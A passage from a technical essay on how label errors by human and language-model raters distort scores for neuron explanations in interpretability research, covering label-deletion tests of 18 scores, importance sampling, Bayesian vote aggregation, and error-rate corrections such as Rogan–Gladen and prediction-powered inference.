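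Noise can also give a worse explanation a clearly higher score. Suppose another neuron fires only on the dataset's 100 snakes and 100 of its 4,900 other wild animals. With clean labels, "snake" has a correlation of 0.71 and "wild animal" has 0.19. At 13% errors, "snake" falls to 0.07 and "wild animal" only to 0.10. The IoU ranking also reverses, with "snake" falling from 0.50 to 0.015 and "wild animal" from 0.04 to 0.017.

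In this case, collecting more images would only make the wrong answer more certain. When most positive labels are false, the labels' standard deviation is similar for all fairly rare concepts. The correlation then ranks explanations mostly by *R* − π, which is close to recall for such concepts. Like recall, it therefore tends to be higher for broad explanations, and "wild animal" has twice the recall of "snake".

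### When rankings survive

For a single concept, label errors shrink the correlation by the same factor for every neuron, since the factor depends only on α, β and π. If one neuron detects lizards better than another, it also has the higher expected correlation with noisy lizard labels. Noisy labels are therefore fairly safe to use for finding the neuron that best detects a given concept, provided the errors are independent of all the neurons and there are enough images.

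The ROC area and balanced error, the average of a detector's false-positive and false-negative rates, also keep their expected order. Menon and colleagues show that, among weighted sums of those two rates, only balanced error and its multiples always have a straight-line relation between their clean and noisy values. Their result allows the mix of inputs to change as well as the labels. Here the images stay the same, so the correlation keeps its order too.

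Plain accuracy is less robust to label errors. *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (2013) points out that choosing a classifier by its error rate on contaminated labels is suboptimal when the classes are unequal in size. For example, if annotators miss 60% of kettles, a neuron that never fires matches more of the labels than a perfect kettle neuron.

Label errors can badly distort how IoU ranks neurons, even for a single concept. A neuron that fires on all 50,000 images has an IoU of 0.001 for "lizard" when the labels are correct. With 13% errors, its IoU rises to 0.13, about twenty times that of a neuron that fires on every lizard image and no others. Label errors don't change the ranking if every neuron counts as active on the same number of images, such as its top 5%. With a cut-off at some fraction of each neuron's maximum, neurons can be active on different numbers of images,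 so the ranking can still change.

Label errors lower the scores of rare concepts more than those of common ones, which makes it riskier to use scores to choose among several explanations for one neuron. Comparisons between explanation methods have the same problem because each method proposes its own concepts, so methods that tend to give narrow descriptions are at a disadvantage.

In a real comparison, the best method stayed on top, but the order below it was less stable. *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compared five methods on 100 neurons from each of two image networks and combined the same human ratings in three ways. Linear Explanations came first on both networks under all three approaches. On ViT-B-16, its average correlation was 0.12 with a majority vote and 0.25 when the ratings were combined with predictions from the image-text model SigLIP. On the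 same network, the language-model agent MAIA was last with a majority vote and third with SigLIP. The lower-ranked methods were often within a standard error or two of each other, so the paper's description of the order as "quite consistent" is fair mainly for first place.

### When the labeler and the unit make the same mistake

So far, the labeler's errors have had nothing to do with the unit. If the two tend to go wrong on the same images, the covariance gains an extra part:

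noisy covariance = (1 − α − β) × clean covariance + πΓ₁ + (1 − π)Γ₀

Γ₁ is the covariance between the labeler's errors and the unit's errors on images with the concept, and Γ₀ is the same covariance on images without it. Both are zero when the errors are independent. *Independence Tests Without Ground Truth for Noisy Learners* (2020) uses this measure for pairs of classifiers.

Suppose the 50,000 images include 50 dogs and 50 wolves, and a neuron fires on all 100. "Dog" is therefore a poor explanation, with a true correlation of 0.71. If the labeler mistakes every wolf for a dog but makes no other errors, the labels match the activations exactly, and "dog" gets a correlation of 1. If the labeler had mistaken 50 random images for dogs instead of the wolves, the expected score would have been 0.50.

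An ordinary audit would not find this problem, because 99.9% of the labels are correct. Yet the 50 wrong ones account for half of the measured covariance. The explanation "dog or wolf" would also score 1, but a method that is biased toward short explanations would return "dog".

Missing the same objects as the neuron does has the same effect. If a neuron fires only on the 25 dogs that are large in the picture, and the annotators label only those 25, "dog" again scores 1 instead of 0.71.

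Labelers and a network's units can easily share confusions. A network trained on ImageNet learns from its labels, and researchers often test explanations of that network on ImageNet's validation labels. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller note that researchers often treat this validation set as clean, despite its known errors. If the training labels confuse kayaks and canoes in the same way as the validation labels, the network's units and the test labels will share that error.

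*How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) describes a similar risk in text classification. The same language model produced both the training and test labels for a model called Laya. A second labeler, from a different model family, disagreed with the first on 37 of 1,065 test items. On those 37, Laya gave the first labeler's answer about 22 times and the second's about 12 times. This is consistent with Laya having inherited the first labeler's mistakes, but the first labeler may have been right more often.

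The paper also estimates that if 3.5% of Laya's training labels were wrong, its accuracy would fall by about 0.1 percentage points for random errors but 1.3 points for errors between easily confused options. This suggests that a network learns consistent errors more readily than random ones. Both estimates are rough because they are interpolated from runs with many more label errors.

Shared errors can also arise without confusion between two concepts, because some images are harder to label than others. *Beyond Top Activations* fits a distribution to the raters' error rates. Its average is 23%, but it implies that a rater is more likely to be wrong than right on about one image-concept pair in eight.

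This could mislead in the lizard example even with the average error rate still at 13%. Suppose the rater mislabels 30% of 5,000 cluttered images and about 11% of the rest. A neuron that fires on every cluttered image but is unrelated to lizards then has a correlation of 0.17 with the "lizard" labels. The perfect lizard neuron still has a correlation of only 0.069, assuming lizards are no more common in cluttered images than elsewhere.

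The ROC area and balanced error would also rank these two neurons in the wrong order. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) proves that when error rates vary between inputs but stay below one half, the classifier with the lowest plain error is the same for clean and noisy labels. This isn't true in general for balanced error or for the F-score, which combines precision and recall.

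One way to identify the clutter neuron is to score it against several unrelated rare concepts labeled by the same raters. If clutter affects those labels in the same way, the neuron will score about 0.17 on each. The lizard neuron will score about zero on everything except "lizard" and concepts that overlap with it.

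## Which scores react when labels are removed or added

Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 scores by deliberately damaging correct labels and checking whether each score dropped. They wanted to know which scores penalize explanations that are too narrow or too broad. Because their method amounts to adding label errors, the results also show which scores annotation mistakes can change.

### The two tests

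Both tests start with a unit, its correct concept and a yes/no label for every input.

- The missing-labels test deletes each "present" label with probability one half. This imitates an explanation that is too narrow, such as "black cat" for a neuron that fires on all cats.
- The extra-labels test turns randomly chosen "absent" labels into "present" ones until there are about twice as many. This imitates an explanation that is too broad, such as "animal" for a neuron that fires only on dogs.

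The first test has a false-negative rate β of 50% and no false positives. The second has no false negatives, and its false-positive rate α is π/(1 − π). For a concept in 50 of 50,000 images, α is only 0.1%.

Oikarinen and colleagues rescaled every score to run from 0 to 1 and counted a drop only if it was larger than 0.001. To pass, a score had to drop for more than 90% of units in both tests, on real units and in simulations. There were more than 5,000 real units in eight groups: final-layer and hidden neurons of image networks trained on ImageNet and Places365 (a dataset of scenes), two sets of bird-concept detectors, and the output neurons of two GPT-2 models for the 500 most common tokens. The simulations used ideal units that fire exactly when the concept is present.

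The table gives the share of real units whose score dropped, averaged over the eight groups. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and it always ranks explanations in the same order as IoU. AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve. Cosine similarity is correlation computed without first subtracting the averages.

| Score | Half the labels deleted | Labels doubled | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
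| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | passes |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | passes |
| AUPRC (label predicts activation) | 95.6% | 99.5% | passes |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | passes |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | passes |
| AUPRC (activation predicts label) | 99.2% | 95.6% | borderline |
| Weighted pointwise mutual information | 95.9% | 58.8% | borderline |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% | fails |
| Balanced accuracy (active and inactive inputs) | 98.7% | 53.7% | fails |
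| ROC area (label predicts activation) | 95.0% | 59.2% | fails |
| Correlation, top-and-random sample | 87.8% | 60.3% | fails |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | fails |
| ROC area (activation predicts label) | 52.8% | 100% | fails |
| Balanced accuracy (labeled and unlabeled inputs) | 64.2% | 99.5% | fails |
| Mean activation difference | 59.8% | 99.3% | fails |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | fails |
| Rank correlation (Spearman) | 64.1% | 49.2% | fails |
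| Rank correlation, top-and-random sample | 80.0% | 59.8% | fails |

Recall never drops when labels are added, because extra labels can't reduce the share of active inputs that carry one. Precision doesn't reliably drop when labels are removed, because deleting labels at random leaves its expected value unchanged and it rises about as often as it falls.

On the final layer of the Places365 network, some scores reacted to deleted labels less consistently than the averages suggest. IoU and F1 dropped for only 57% of units, and AUPRC for 84%. A strict activation cut-off may be the reason, because IoU behaves much like precision when a unit counts as active on very few images. For example, if 100 images show the concept and the unit is active on only four of them, IoU is 0.040. After half of the 100 labels are deleted, IoU is 0.038 if two of those four images keep their label, but 0.059 if three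 do.

### Why rare concepts cause the failures

Most of the failing scores work well when the concept is common. The next table instead uses a concept that appears in 0.1% of inputs and a perfect unit, for which every score starts at 1.

| Score | Half the labels deleted | Labels doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.5 | 1 |
| Precision | 1 | 0.5 |
| IoU | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Correlation | 0.71 | 0.71 |
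| Accuracy | 0.9995 | 0.999 |
| ROC area (activation predicts label) | 0.9997 | 0.75 |

Accuracy hardly changes because nearly all inputs neither activate the unit nor contain the concept, and these still count as correct. The ROC area hardly changes when labels are deleted because the mislabeled images are so few, for example 25 unlabeled lizards among 49,950 images that really have none. The real units show the same dependence on prevalence. Deleting labels lowered this ROC area for all the bird-concept units, whose concepts each appear in at least 5% of images, and for 21% of units on the final layer of the ImageNet network, where most concepts are far rarer.

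The threshold of 0.001 looks arbitrary, and it does affect the results for some scores. Doubling the labels in the table lowers accuracy by exactly 0.001, so accuracy counted as dropping in 48% of simulated trials. With a threshold of 0.0001, accuracy would react to doubled labels for 99.9% of the ImageNet final-layer units instead of 61.5%. But it would still fail to react for rarer concepts, because the drop shrinks as concepts become rarer and eventually falls below any threshold. IoU, by contrast, falls by half at every prevalence. This difference matters most for features of sparse autoencoders, because training pushes them to be active on few inputs.

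Uneven sampling can keep a good score from reacting to added labels. In top-and-random sampling, which is common for language models, half the test inputs are drawn from those that activate the unit most and half are random. Oikarinen and colleagues drew 25 of each. If doubling the number of labels adds them to 0.1% of inputs, the chance that any of the 25 random inputs gets one is about 2.5%. The simulated score fell in 2.7% of trials. They suspect this is why some GPT-2 explanations with very high correlations on such samples have fairly low F1 scores. *NeuronScope* (2026), a system that explains neurons with several meanings, scores explanations by the correlation between predicted and true activations on held-out inputs. That score passes the tests, provided the inputs are sampled evenly or the result is reweighted.

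### Test images made from prompts

Some evaluators avoid labeling images by generating images of the concept. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) tests its method for labeling neurons this way, on 200 neurons in each of five ImageNet classifiers. For each candidate concept, Stable Diffusion generated 40 images from the prompt "photograph of a" plus the concept's name. A label's score is the neuron's average activation on that label's 40 images, rescaled so that the candidate with the weakest response gets 0 and the one with the strongest gets 1.

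The prompt serves as an incomplete reference label. An image made for "mug handle" almost certainly shows a mug, but it doesn't count as a picture of one. The score also cannot penalize a label for being too narrow. If a neuron responds equally to all dogs, 40 poodles activate it as much as 40 assorted dogs, so "poodle" scores as well as "dog".

The rescaling is also a problem when neurons respond similarly to every concept. In the earliest block of one network, this gave random labels a score of about 0.5, and SemanticLens's labels scored only 0.51 to 0.58.

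*CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) compares the generated images with a control set of ordinary photos from the classes the network was trained on. Suppose there are 50 generated coffee mugs, and the controls are ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, which include 50 coffee mugs. A perfect mug neuron fires on all 100 mugs, but only the generated ones are labeled as mugs. IoU is then 0.5 even though the explanation is right, while the ROC area is 0.9995. CoSy uses the ROC area and the mean activation difference, which makes sense because both hardly change when these labels are missing. For the same reason, neither can detect an explanation that is too narrow, and Oikarinen and colleagues advise against relying on them alone.

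CoSy's own check doesn't test for this. On the output neurons of one network, the correct class names had an average area under the ROC curve of 0.98, compared with 0.47 for random names. This shows that the score can separate "dog" from an unrelated name like "submarine", which is much easier than separating "dog" from "poodle".

Scores of this kind are still in use. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) checks explanations by precision, the share of generated images that activate the neuron. It reports an average of 86% for its method and 58% for the best competitor. The method also uses this measure to remove bad concepts, so part of its lead may come from that selection.

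Which method performs best can also depend on the score. In *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026) found that their method's labels produced the highest activations on generated images, about 11% above those of Linear Explanations. On real images, Linear Explanations correlated better with SigLIP's labels, at 0.28 against 0.24 with the basic vocabulary. Neither result settles which method is better. Linear Explanations has an advantage on correlation because it fits its explanations to soft labels like SigLIP's. Bouanani and colleagues' method tends to choose specific labels, such as "thatch palm" where Linear Explanations chose "palm", and activation on generated images can't show whether such a label is too specific.

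Networks may also respond differently to generated images. Kopf and colleagues found slightly higher activations on generated images than on real ones of the same class, though the two overlapped heavily. *Do CNNs Internally Represent Real and Fake Images Differently?* (2026) studied hidden neurons and found that, in one setting, the real image had the higher activation in 68% of pairs. A low score could therefore reflect the generator's style rather than a wrong explanation.

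Oikarinen and colleagues suggest two remedies. An evaluator can measure precision on generated images and recall on real ones, then combine the two into an F1 score. Alternatively, another model can label all the images, including the controls, though this adds that model's errors.

### Units whose function is known

Passing the two tests is necessary for a good score but not sufficient. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, mainly on output neurons, whose correct explanation is the class or token they predict. They scored every pairing of a neuron with a candidate explanation and used another AUPRC to measure how highly the correct pairs ranked. This AUPRC is 1 when every correct pair outranks every incorrect one and about 0 for random guessing.

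Across ten settings, correlation had the highest average (0.877), followed by cosine similarity (0.867), AUPRC (0.841), F1 and IoU (both 0.814), precision (0.804), recall (0.672) and rank correlation (0.085).

Cosine similarity is sensitive to constant shifts in activation, a flaw that is hidden by its high average. When the team added 1 to every activation of some bird-concept units, its result fell from 0.90 to 0.04 according to the paper's table, and the text gives an even larger drop. The other scores did not change. The next layer can cancel a constant shift, so the shift has no functional importance and correlation is the safer choice.

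Three pairs of settings are especially useful here because only the source of the labels differs within each pair. One setting used the dataset's labels and the other used SigLIP's.

| Score | ImageNet classes: dataset / SigLIP | Classes and superclasses: dataset / SigLIP | Places365: dataset / SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 1.00 / 0.97 | 0.94 / 0.70 | 0.97 / 0.83 |
| AUPRC | 1.00 / 0.99 | 0.88 / 0.75 | 0.96 / 0.87 |
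| F1 and IoU | 1.00 / 0.95 | 0.88 / 0.70 | 0.96 / 0.79 |
| Recall | 1.00 / 0.86 | 0.08 / 0.58 | 0.96 / 0.76 |

With the dataset's labels, nearly any score can match 1,000 separate classes to their neurons. Adding superclasses such as "animal" lowers recall's result from 1.00 to 0.08, because the broad concepts also get perfect recall. Switching to SigLIP's labels raises the result to 0.58, probably because SigLIP doesn't label every dog as an animal, so the broad concepts no longer get perfect recall. The labeling errors seem to have accidentally improved the result of a bad score.

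AUPRC beat correlation in all three settings with SigLIP labels, so it may be the better choice when a model does the labeling. However, three settings are not many. SigLIP's labels are also graded instead of yes/no, so labeling errors may not explain the whole difference.

### The trade-off

A score that drops when a test deletes labels also drops when an annotator forgets them. Suppose a unit fires on 100 images, 50 of which are labeled "kettle", and no other images have that label. The IoU is then 0.5. The unit may respond to kettles and something else, or it may respond only to kettles, half of which the annotators missed. The activations and labels are identical in both cases, so any score computed from them alone is also the same.

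The failing scores avoid some of these errors by ignoring part of the evidence. Recall uses only the labels on active inputs, so it held up for the perfect lizard neuron while correlation fell sharply. But false labels on inactive inputs look exactly like an explanation that is too broad, so a score that ignores these labels also can't detect overly broad explanations. This stability also doesn't guarantee good rankings, since in both comparisons where recall started out well, it lost more than correlation did when SigLIP's labels replaced the dataset's.

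A careful evaluator would therefore use a score that passes and get the missing information elsewhere, most directly by looking at the images where the unit and the labels disagree. If most of the 50 unlabeled images show kettles, the labels were at fault. The evaluator also needs to check some of the agreements, because correcting only the disagreements can only improve the result and would miss any mistakes that the labeler and the unit share.

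Reporting precision and recall separately also helps. High recall with low precision suggests either a broad explanation or false "present" labels, and the reverse suggests a narrow explanation or missing labels. For rare concepts, the false "present" labels are worth checking first, because a false-positive rate of 0.1% can do as much damage as missing half of the concept's images.

Finally, the evaluator can alter labels as the tests do, but at realistic rates, by estimating α and β from a sample and adding errors to the existing labels at those rates. If a different explanation often ranks first when the comparison is repeated, the original ranking was sensitive to label errors.

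All this takes more labeling than measuring recall, which requires labels only for the inputs that activate the unit. Oikarinen and colleagues say this is a main reason human evaluations so often measure only recall.

### Real superclasses and imperfect starting labels

The tests change labels at random, but "reptile" differs from "lizard" by a specific set of animals. To see whether this matters, Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the extra-labels test on 1,000 ImageNet neurons, using each class's smallest superclass in WordNet, a hierarchy of English word meanings. They repeated the missing-labels test on 400 superclass units, using the largest subclass of each.

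Correlation still dropped for at least 99.6% of units in both tests. IoU dropped for 99.8% with real superclasses and 91.6% with real subclasses. The team calls the results "essentially identical" to those of the random version. The same scores pass, but some of the numbers differ. In the extra-labels test, balanced accuracy over active and inactive inputs went from 0% in the random version to 65% with real superclasses. Real superclasses often contain more than two classes, so they may have added more labels than the random test did.

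This check supports using the tests to model broad and narrow explanations. It does not cover systematic annotation errors, which can raise a passing score instead of lowering it, for example when annotators fail to label the same dogs that the unit misses.

The tests also treat the starting labels as correct, although ImageNet contains labeling errors. For hidden neurons, the "correct" concept is the class or superclass with the highest IoU, which may give IoU an advantage on those neurons.

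A score that passes with clean labels can fail to detect broad explanations when the labels are noisy, as it did with "lizard" and "reptile" when the rater was wrong 13% of the time. Running the extra-labels test on that rater's "lizard" labels wouldn't reveal the problem. The test would double all 6,537 labels, including the false ones, and the correlation would fall from 0.069 to about 0.045, which counts as a clear drop.

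## Correcting for the errors of human and model raters

When 99% of the "lizard" labels are false, the evaluator has to get better labels or correct for the bad ones, because switching to a better score doesn't help. *Beyond Top Activations*, the crowdsourced comparison of five explanation methods, tried to get better labels on a small budget. It aimed to estimate the correlation between a neuron's activations and correct labels over ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. Three raters per image, at $0.004 per judgment, would cost $600 for a single explanation, so the team had to use fewer images and get more information from each judgment.

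### How often paid raters are wrong

In the 2025 version of the study, the team got its 13% error rate by comparing nine raters' answers with ImageNet's labels on 300 inputs. In the published version, which used 600 inputs for each of ten neurons, the rate was about 23%. Every rater was experienced, with over 10,000 approved tasks and an approval rate above 98%.

The raters' mistakes were probably not independent, and adding raters can't correct a mistake they all make. Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.40. If each rater got a random 23% of the images wrong, kappa could be at most (1 − 2 × 0.23)², or 0.29. Many misses and hardly any false alarms could explain most of the gap, but it seems more likely that the raters got the same images wrong, or that ImageNet's label was wrong and the raters were right.

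Real explanations are harder to judge than ImageNet classes. In the main study, kappa fell to 0.27 for one network and 0.19 for the other. This doesn't prove that the raters made more mistakes, because kappa also falls when a concept is rare. But some raters had to decide whether a photo showed "Undetermined Selectivity", one of MAIA's explanations. When three of the authors labeled a sample of the ImageNet test, their kappa was 0.77.

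### Choosing which images to label

If we subtract the mean from the activations and the labels and divide each by its standard deviation, the correlation is the average product of activation and label. For a rare concept, a handful of images contribute nearly all of that average. A random sample of 180 images has only about a one in six chance of including any of the 50 lizards.

Importance sampling draws the influential images more often. The best scheme picks each image with a probability proportional to the size of its product. Calculating these probabilities requires the true labels, so the team used SigLIP's guesses instead. They then weighted each sampled image to correct for the uneven sampling, so an image that was 100 times as likely to appear as in a uniform random draw counts one hundredth as much.

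SigLIP's predictions determine 80% of the sampling probability, and the other 20% is spread evenly across all images. Every image is therefore at least a fifth as likely to be drawn as it would be under uniform sampling, and no weight exceeds 5. Without this floor, a lizard image to which SigLIP gave a very low score might almost never be drawn, and its large weight would make it dominate the result if it were.

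According to *Beyond Top Activations*, this reduces the number of images needed about 13-fold. The reduction depends on how well SigLIP recognizes the concept. In a test with 180 images per neuron, SigLIP recognized the concepts of 1,059 neurons almost perfectly, and the average error in the correlation fell from 68% to 9% of the true value. For 217 neurons whose concepts SigLIP could barely detect, the average error fell only from 27.1% to 26.8%.

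### Weighing the votes

Importance sampling doesn't remove the raters' errors. The usual remedy is a majority vote, but if three raters err independently 13% of the time, the majority is still wrong on

3 × 0.13² × 0.87 + 0.13³ = 4.6%

of images. That is 46 times the prevalence of a concept found in 0.1% of images. At a 23% error rate, the majority of three is wrong 13.4% of the time, and even a majority of nine is wrong 3.5% of the time.

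Bayesian aggregation replaces the vote with the probability that the concept is present. It starts from a prior probability and updates it with each rating. If all raters have the error rate η, the rule is

posterior odds = prior odds × ((1 − η)/η)^(yes votes − no votes)

Suppose two of three raters vote "lizard", the rater error rate η is 13%, and the prior probability of "lizard" is 0.05. The prior odds are 0.05/0.95, or 0.053, and the one-vote lead multiplies them by 0.87/0.13, or 6.7. The posterior odds are therefore 0.35, a probability of 0.26. If η is 23%, the probability is only 0.15. A majority vote would record a 1 in both cases.

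The posterior works better because most false labels come from split votes. If three raters who each err 13% of the time label all 50,000 images, a majority vote wrongly marks about 2,313 images as lizards, and 2,203 of those have only two "yes" votes. The next table shows the correlation that a perfect lizard neuron would get, assuming independent errors.

| How the ratings are combined | 13% errors | 23% errors |
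|---|---|---|
| One rater | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Majority of three | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Posterior, prior 5% | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Posterior, prior 0.1% (the true prevalence) | 0.39 | 0.13 |

Using posterior probabilities for the labels instead of a majority vote roughly doubles the correlation, but it still falls short of the correct value of 1. When each rater mislabels 23% of examples, a majority vote of three raters is no more accurate than a single rater who mislabels 13%.

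The team reports that Bayesian aggregation cuts the number of ratings needed to about a third. Letting the error rate vary from image to image did slightly worse, though it sounds more realistic. The team suspects that even nine ratings are too few to tell which images are hard.

### What the main study found

With both techniques, the team could test an explanation with 180 images and three raters for $2.16. The whole study covered 1,000 neuron-explanation pairs and cost $2,160. Random sampling with majority votes would have cost roughly $90,000 for the same accuracy, about 40 times as much. The team still expected an average error of around 25% in each correlation with a fixed prior, and around 20% if SigLIP supplied the prior.

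On ResNet-50, as on the other network, the scores depended heavily on how the team combined the ratings. The average for Linear Explanations was 0.12 with a majority vote, 0.13 with a fixed prior of 0.05, and 0.18 with SigLIP's prior. Anyone who quotes a correlation from such a study should therefore say how the ratings were combined. The ranking of the explanation methods changed much less, and Linear Explanations came first throughout.

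This result is partly circular. SigLIP was used to choose which images to show, to supply the prior, and, earlier, to pick the five finalists from a larger field. The tested version of Linear Explanations also uses SigLIP to find its explanations. SigLIP's prior can outweigh the raters' answers. If SigLIP gives a 0.9 probability that an image contains a lizard and two of three raters say it doesn't, the posterior at a 23% error rate is still 0.73. An explanation that fits SigLIP's mistakes can then score higher than it should.

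With SigLIP's prior, Linear Explanations beat CLIP-Dissect, the runner-up in the fixed-prior results, by a statistically significant margin on both networks (p = 0.002 and 0.004). With the fixed prior, Linear Explanations still came first, but its lead over CLIP-Dissect was not significant on either network (p = 0.06 and 0.43) and could be chance.

But the SigLIP prior also helped a method that doesn't use SigLIP. On ResNet-50, it raised INVERT's score by 50%, and that of Linear Explanations, which does use SigLIP, by 48%. On ViT-B-16, Linear Explanations gained the most. Switching to the newer SigLIP 2 gave similar results, but the two models are closely related, so a prior from a model that none of the tested methods rely on would be a better check.

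The team also found that SigLIP without human raters had only about 15% more error than their human study. This comparison used ImageNet classes, which SigLIP classifies well, so it is weaker evidence of how accurately SigLIP would rate an explanation like "Vibrant Green Elements in Nature".

### Language models as raters

When the rater is a language model, its errors are hard to measure because most tests compare its answers with the unit's activations. If the rater predicts that a unit fires on a text and the unit doesn't, either the rater misread the text or the explanation is wrong. Only people who check the text against the explanation can tell which.

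*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested 300 GPT-2 XL neuron explanations that had scored at least 0.8 when GPT-4 simulated the activations. On new sentences, the neurons fired on only 64% of the phrases that matched their explanations, and the explanations covered only 50% of the phrases on which the neurons fired. The simulation missed this partly because it used a top-and-random sample of only ten texts, which rarely includes one that would expose an overly broad explanation.

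Newer measurements vary widely with the task.

| Source | Rater | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *C²R* | GPT-5-mini | Three people, 30 features | 97.3% of predictions match, scores correlate at 0.74 |
| *From Input to Output* | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-Sol, 250 features | Same pass/fail verdict in 87.1% and 80.4% of cases |
| *Mechanistic Knobs* | Qwen3-235B | Three psychologists, 723 candidate features | α = 31%, β = 25% |
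| Paulo and Belrose | A language model | People, 56 features | Rank correlation of scores 0.85 |

The two results from *C²R* (2026), a paper on training better sparse autoencoders, can both hold, although they seem to conflict. Each person made 450 predictions. If these were spread evenly, each feature's score is based on 15 of them, and when most scores are close together, one or two disagreements can reorder the features. A high match rate can also be easy to reach. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) describes the test in the benchmark SAEBench, where the judge sees 14 texts, 10 of them random. If the feature doesn't activate on any of those 10, a judge that always answers "none" is right 71% of the time.

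*From Input to Output* (2026) compared two recent models as judges on two scores, one for a feature's effect on the model's output and one for its function. When two judges give opposite verdicts, at least one is wrong, so their average error rate is at least half their disagreement rate, or 6% for the first score and 10% for the second. It could be much higher, because disagreements don't reveal mistakes that both judges make. In a separate check on 40 features, the system's verdicts matched those of two human annotators 95% and 92.5% of the time, and the annotators matched each other 92.5% of the time. These results are encouraging, but the sample is small, and the Wilson interval for the 95% rate (38 of 40) runs from 83% to 99%.

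The worst result comes from *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026), in which a model and a panel of psychologists judged the same candidates. The panel approved 138 and rejected 585. The model kept 103 of the approved candidates, missing 35, but also kept 183 of the rejected ones. The panel had therefore approved only 36% of the 286 candidates the model kept. The paper calls such models "effective auxiliary tools" but has a psychologist audit the labels, which seems wise.

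Paulo and Belrose asked raters to pick the odd one out of five texts, without using explanations. Their human raters mostly found the features more interpretable than the language model did, so the two gave different scores despite the high rank correlation.

How the test items are built can matter more than the rater. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined 1,001 stored Neuronpedia runs in which a language model sees texts with some tokens marked and decides whether the marked tokens fit the explanation. The models' balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on active and inactive texts, was 0.838. A rule that ignored the explanation and only counted the marks reached 0.969. The software had marked an average of 3.6 tokens in inactive texts and 1.9 in active ones. The rule was given the number of marks in each run's inactive texts, but a rule without that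 information still reached 0.902 on new features, compared with 0.844 for the language models.

This doesn't show that the language models relied on the marks. When Chen rebuilt the items so that the marks no longer revealed the answer, the accuracy of one model, Llama 3.1 70B, hardly changed. There is also no evidence that the published rankings are wrong. But an accuracy of 84% is hard to interpret when counting gets 97%. A useful control is to give the rater a shuffled explanation. On texts without such clues, one commercial model's simulated activations correlated with the true ones at 0.33 when it had the right explanation and at 0.01 when it had a wrong one, so it was clearly using the explanation.

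### Correcting with known error rates

If we know α and β, we can correct a total without knowing which labels are wrong. The share of inputs labeled "present" is π′ = α + (1 − α − β)π. Solving for the true prevalence gives the Rogan–Gladen formula, which comes from medical testing:

π = (π′ − α) / (1 − α − β)

For the lizards, (0.13074 − 0.13)/0.74 recovers the true 0.1%. The same correction applied to recall gives *R* = (*R*′ − α)/(1 − α − β). We can also undo the shrinkage of the correlation if we know π and the error rates.

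In practice, α and β are estimates from a sample with trusted labels. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the resulting variance. With *n* inputs that only the rater has labeled, and trusted samples of *m*₀ inputs without the concept and *m*₁ with it, it is approximately

[π′(1 − π′)/*n* + (1 − π)² α(1 − α)/*m*₀ + π² β(1 − β)/*m*₁] / (1 − α − β)²

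For a rare concept, (1 − π)² is almost 1, so the uncertainty in α gets almost full weight, while the uncertainty in β hardly matters. Suppose we check 1,000 images without lizards to estimate the 13% rate. The uncertainty in that estimate alone gives the corrected prevalence a standard error of 1.4 percentage points, which is 14 times the prevalence. Reducing the standard error to half the prevalence would take about 826,000 checks, but the dataset has only 50,000 images.

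Even knowing α exactly isn't enough here, because the number of false labels varies by chance. The formula's estimate of 50 lizards would have a standard error of about 102.

The corrected correlation is just as sensitive to errors in the estimated error rates. With the exact rates, the correction raises the perfect lizard neuron's correlation from 0.069 to 1. If we estimate α at 12.5% instead of 13%, we get a prevalence of 0.77% and a correlation of 0.36. If we estimate it at 13.1%, the prevalence is negative and the correlation is undefined. Estimating α from 1,000 checks could easily produce an error of half a percentage point. For a concept in half the images, the same error changes the corrected correlation only from 1 to 0.99. The method works when the uncertainty in α is much smaller than the prevalence.

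Recall is the exception, because its formula doesn't contain the prevalence. With α at 12.5%, the lizard neuron's noisy recall of 0.87 still corrects to 1.00. But recall can't be used to detect an explanation that is too broad.

Reusing error rates from one setting in another is also risky. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied judges that grade other models' answers. On biology questions, 1 − α − β for the judge Mistral Large was 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on another's. Applying one model's error rates to both can distort the comparison, because the formula divides by 1 − α − β, and a small divisor enlarges any error. In one biology comparison, the corrected result favored the wrong model with high confidence. Explanation methods could have the same problem if a judge makes more errors on long, specific descriptions than on one-word labels.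 Error rates measured on "lizard" may not hold for "reptile" either.

### Using a small trusted sample directly

Prediction-powered inference doesn't need α and β. It takes the rater's average over all inputs and subtracts the rater's average error on a random trusted sample:

estimate = mean rater label − mean of (rater label − true label) in the trusted sample

The errors can follow any pattern, as long as the trusted sample is representative. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that in large samples this estimate varies less than Rogan–Gladen's. Lee and colleagues point out that if the trusted sample has a different prevalence from the full dataset but the same error rates, Rogan–Gladen still works and the simple form of prediction-powered inference doesn't. An evaluator who adds extra lizards to the trusted sample therefore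 has to reweight it before using that simple form.

For rare concepts, the simple method can be worse than ignoring the rater. With 500 trusted images and the 13% rater, the simple method's standard error for the lizards' prevalence is about 1.5 percentage points, compared with 0.14 points using the trusted labels alone.

An improved version, PPI++, multiplies the rater's contribution by a weight λ, chosen to minimize the variance. For the lizards, the best λ is about 0.006, so the method almost entirely discounts the rater's labels. The gain over using only the trusted labels depends on the squared correlation between the rater's labels and the truth, which here is 0.069², or about 0.5%. The 50,000 ratings therefore replace only two or three of the 500 trusted checks. The trusted sample isn't much use either, since 61% of random samples of 500 images contain no lizard.

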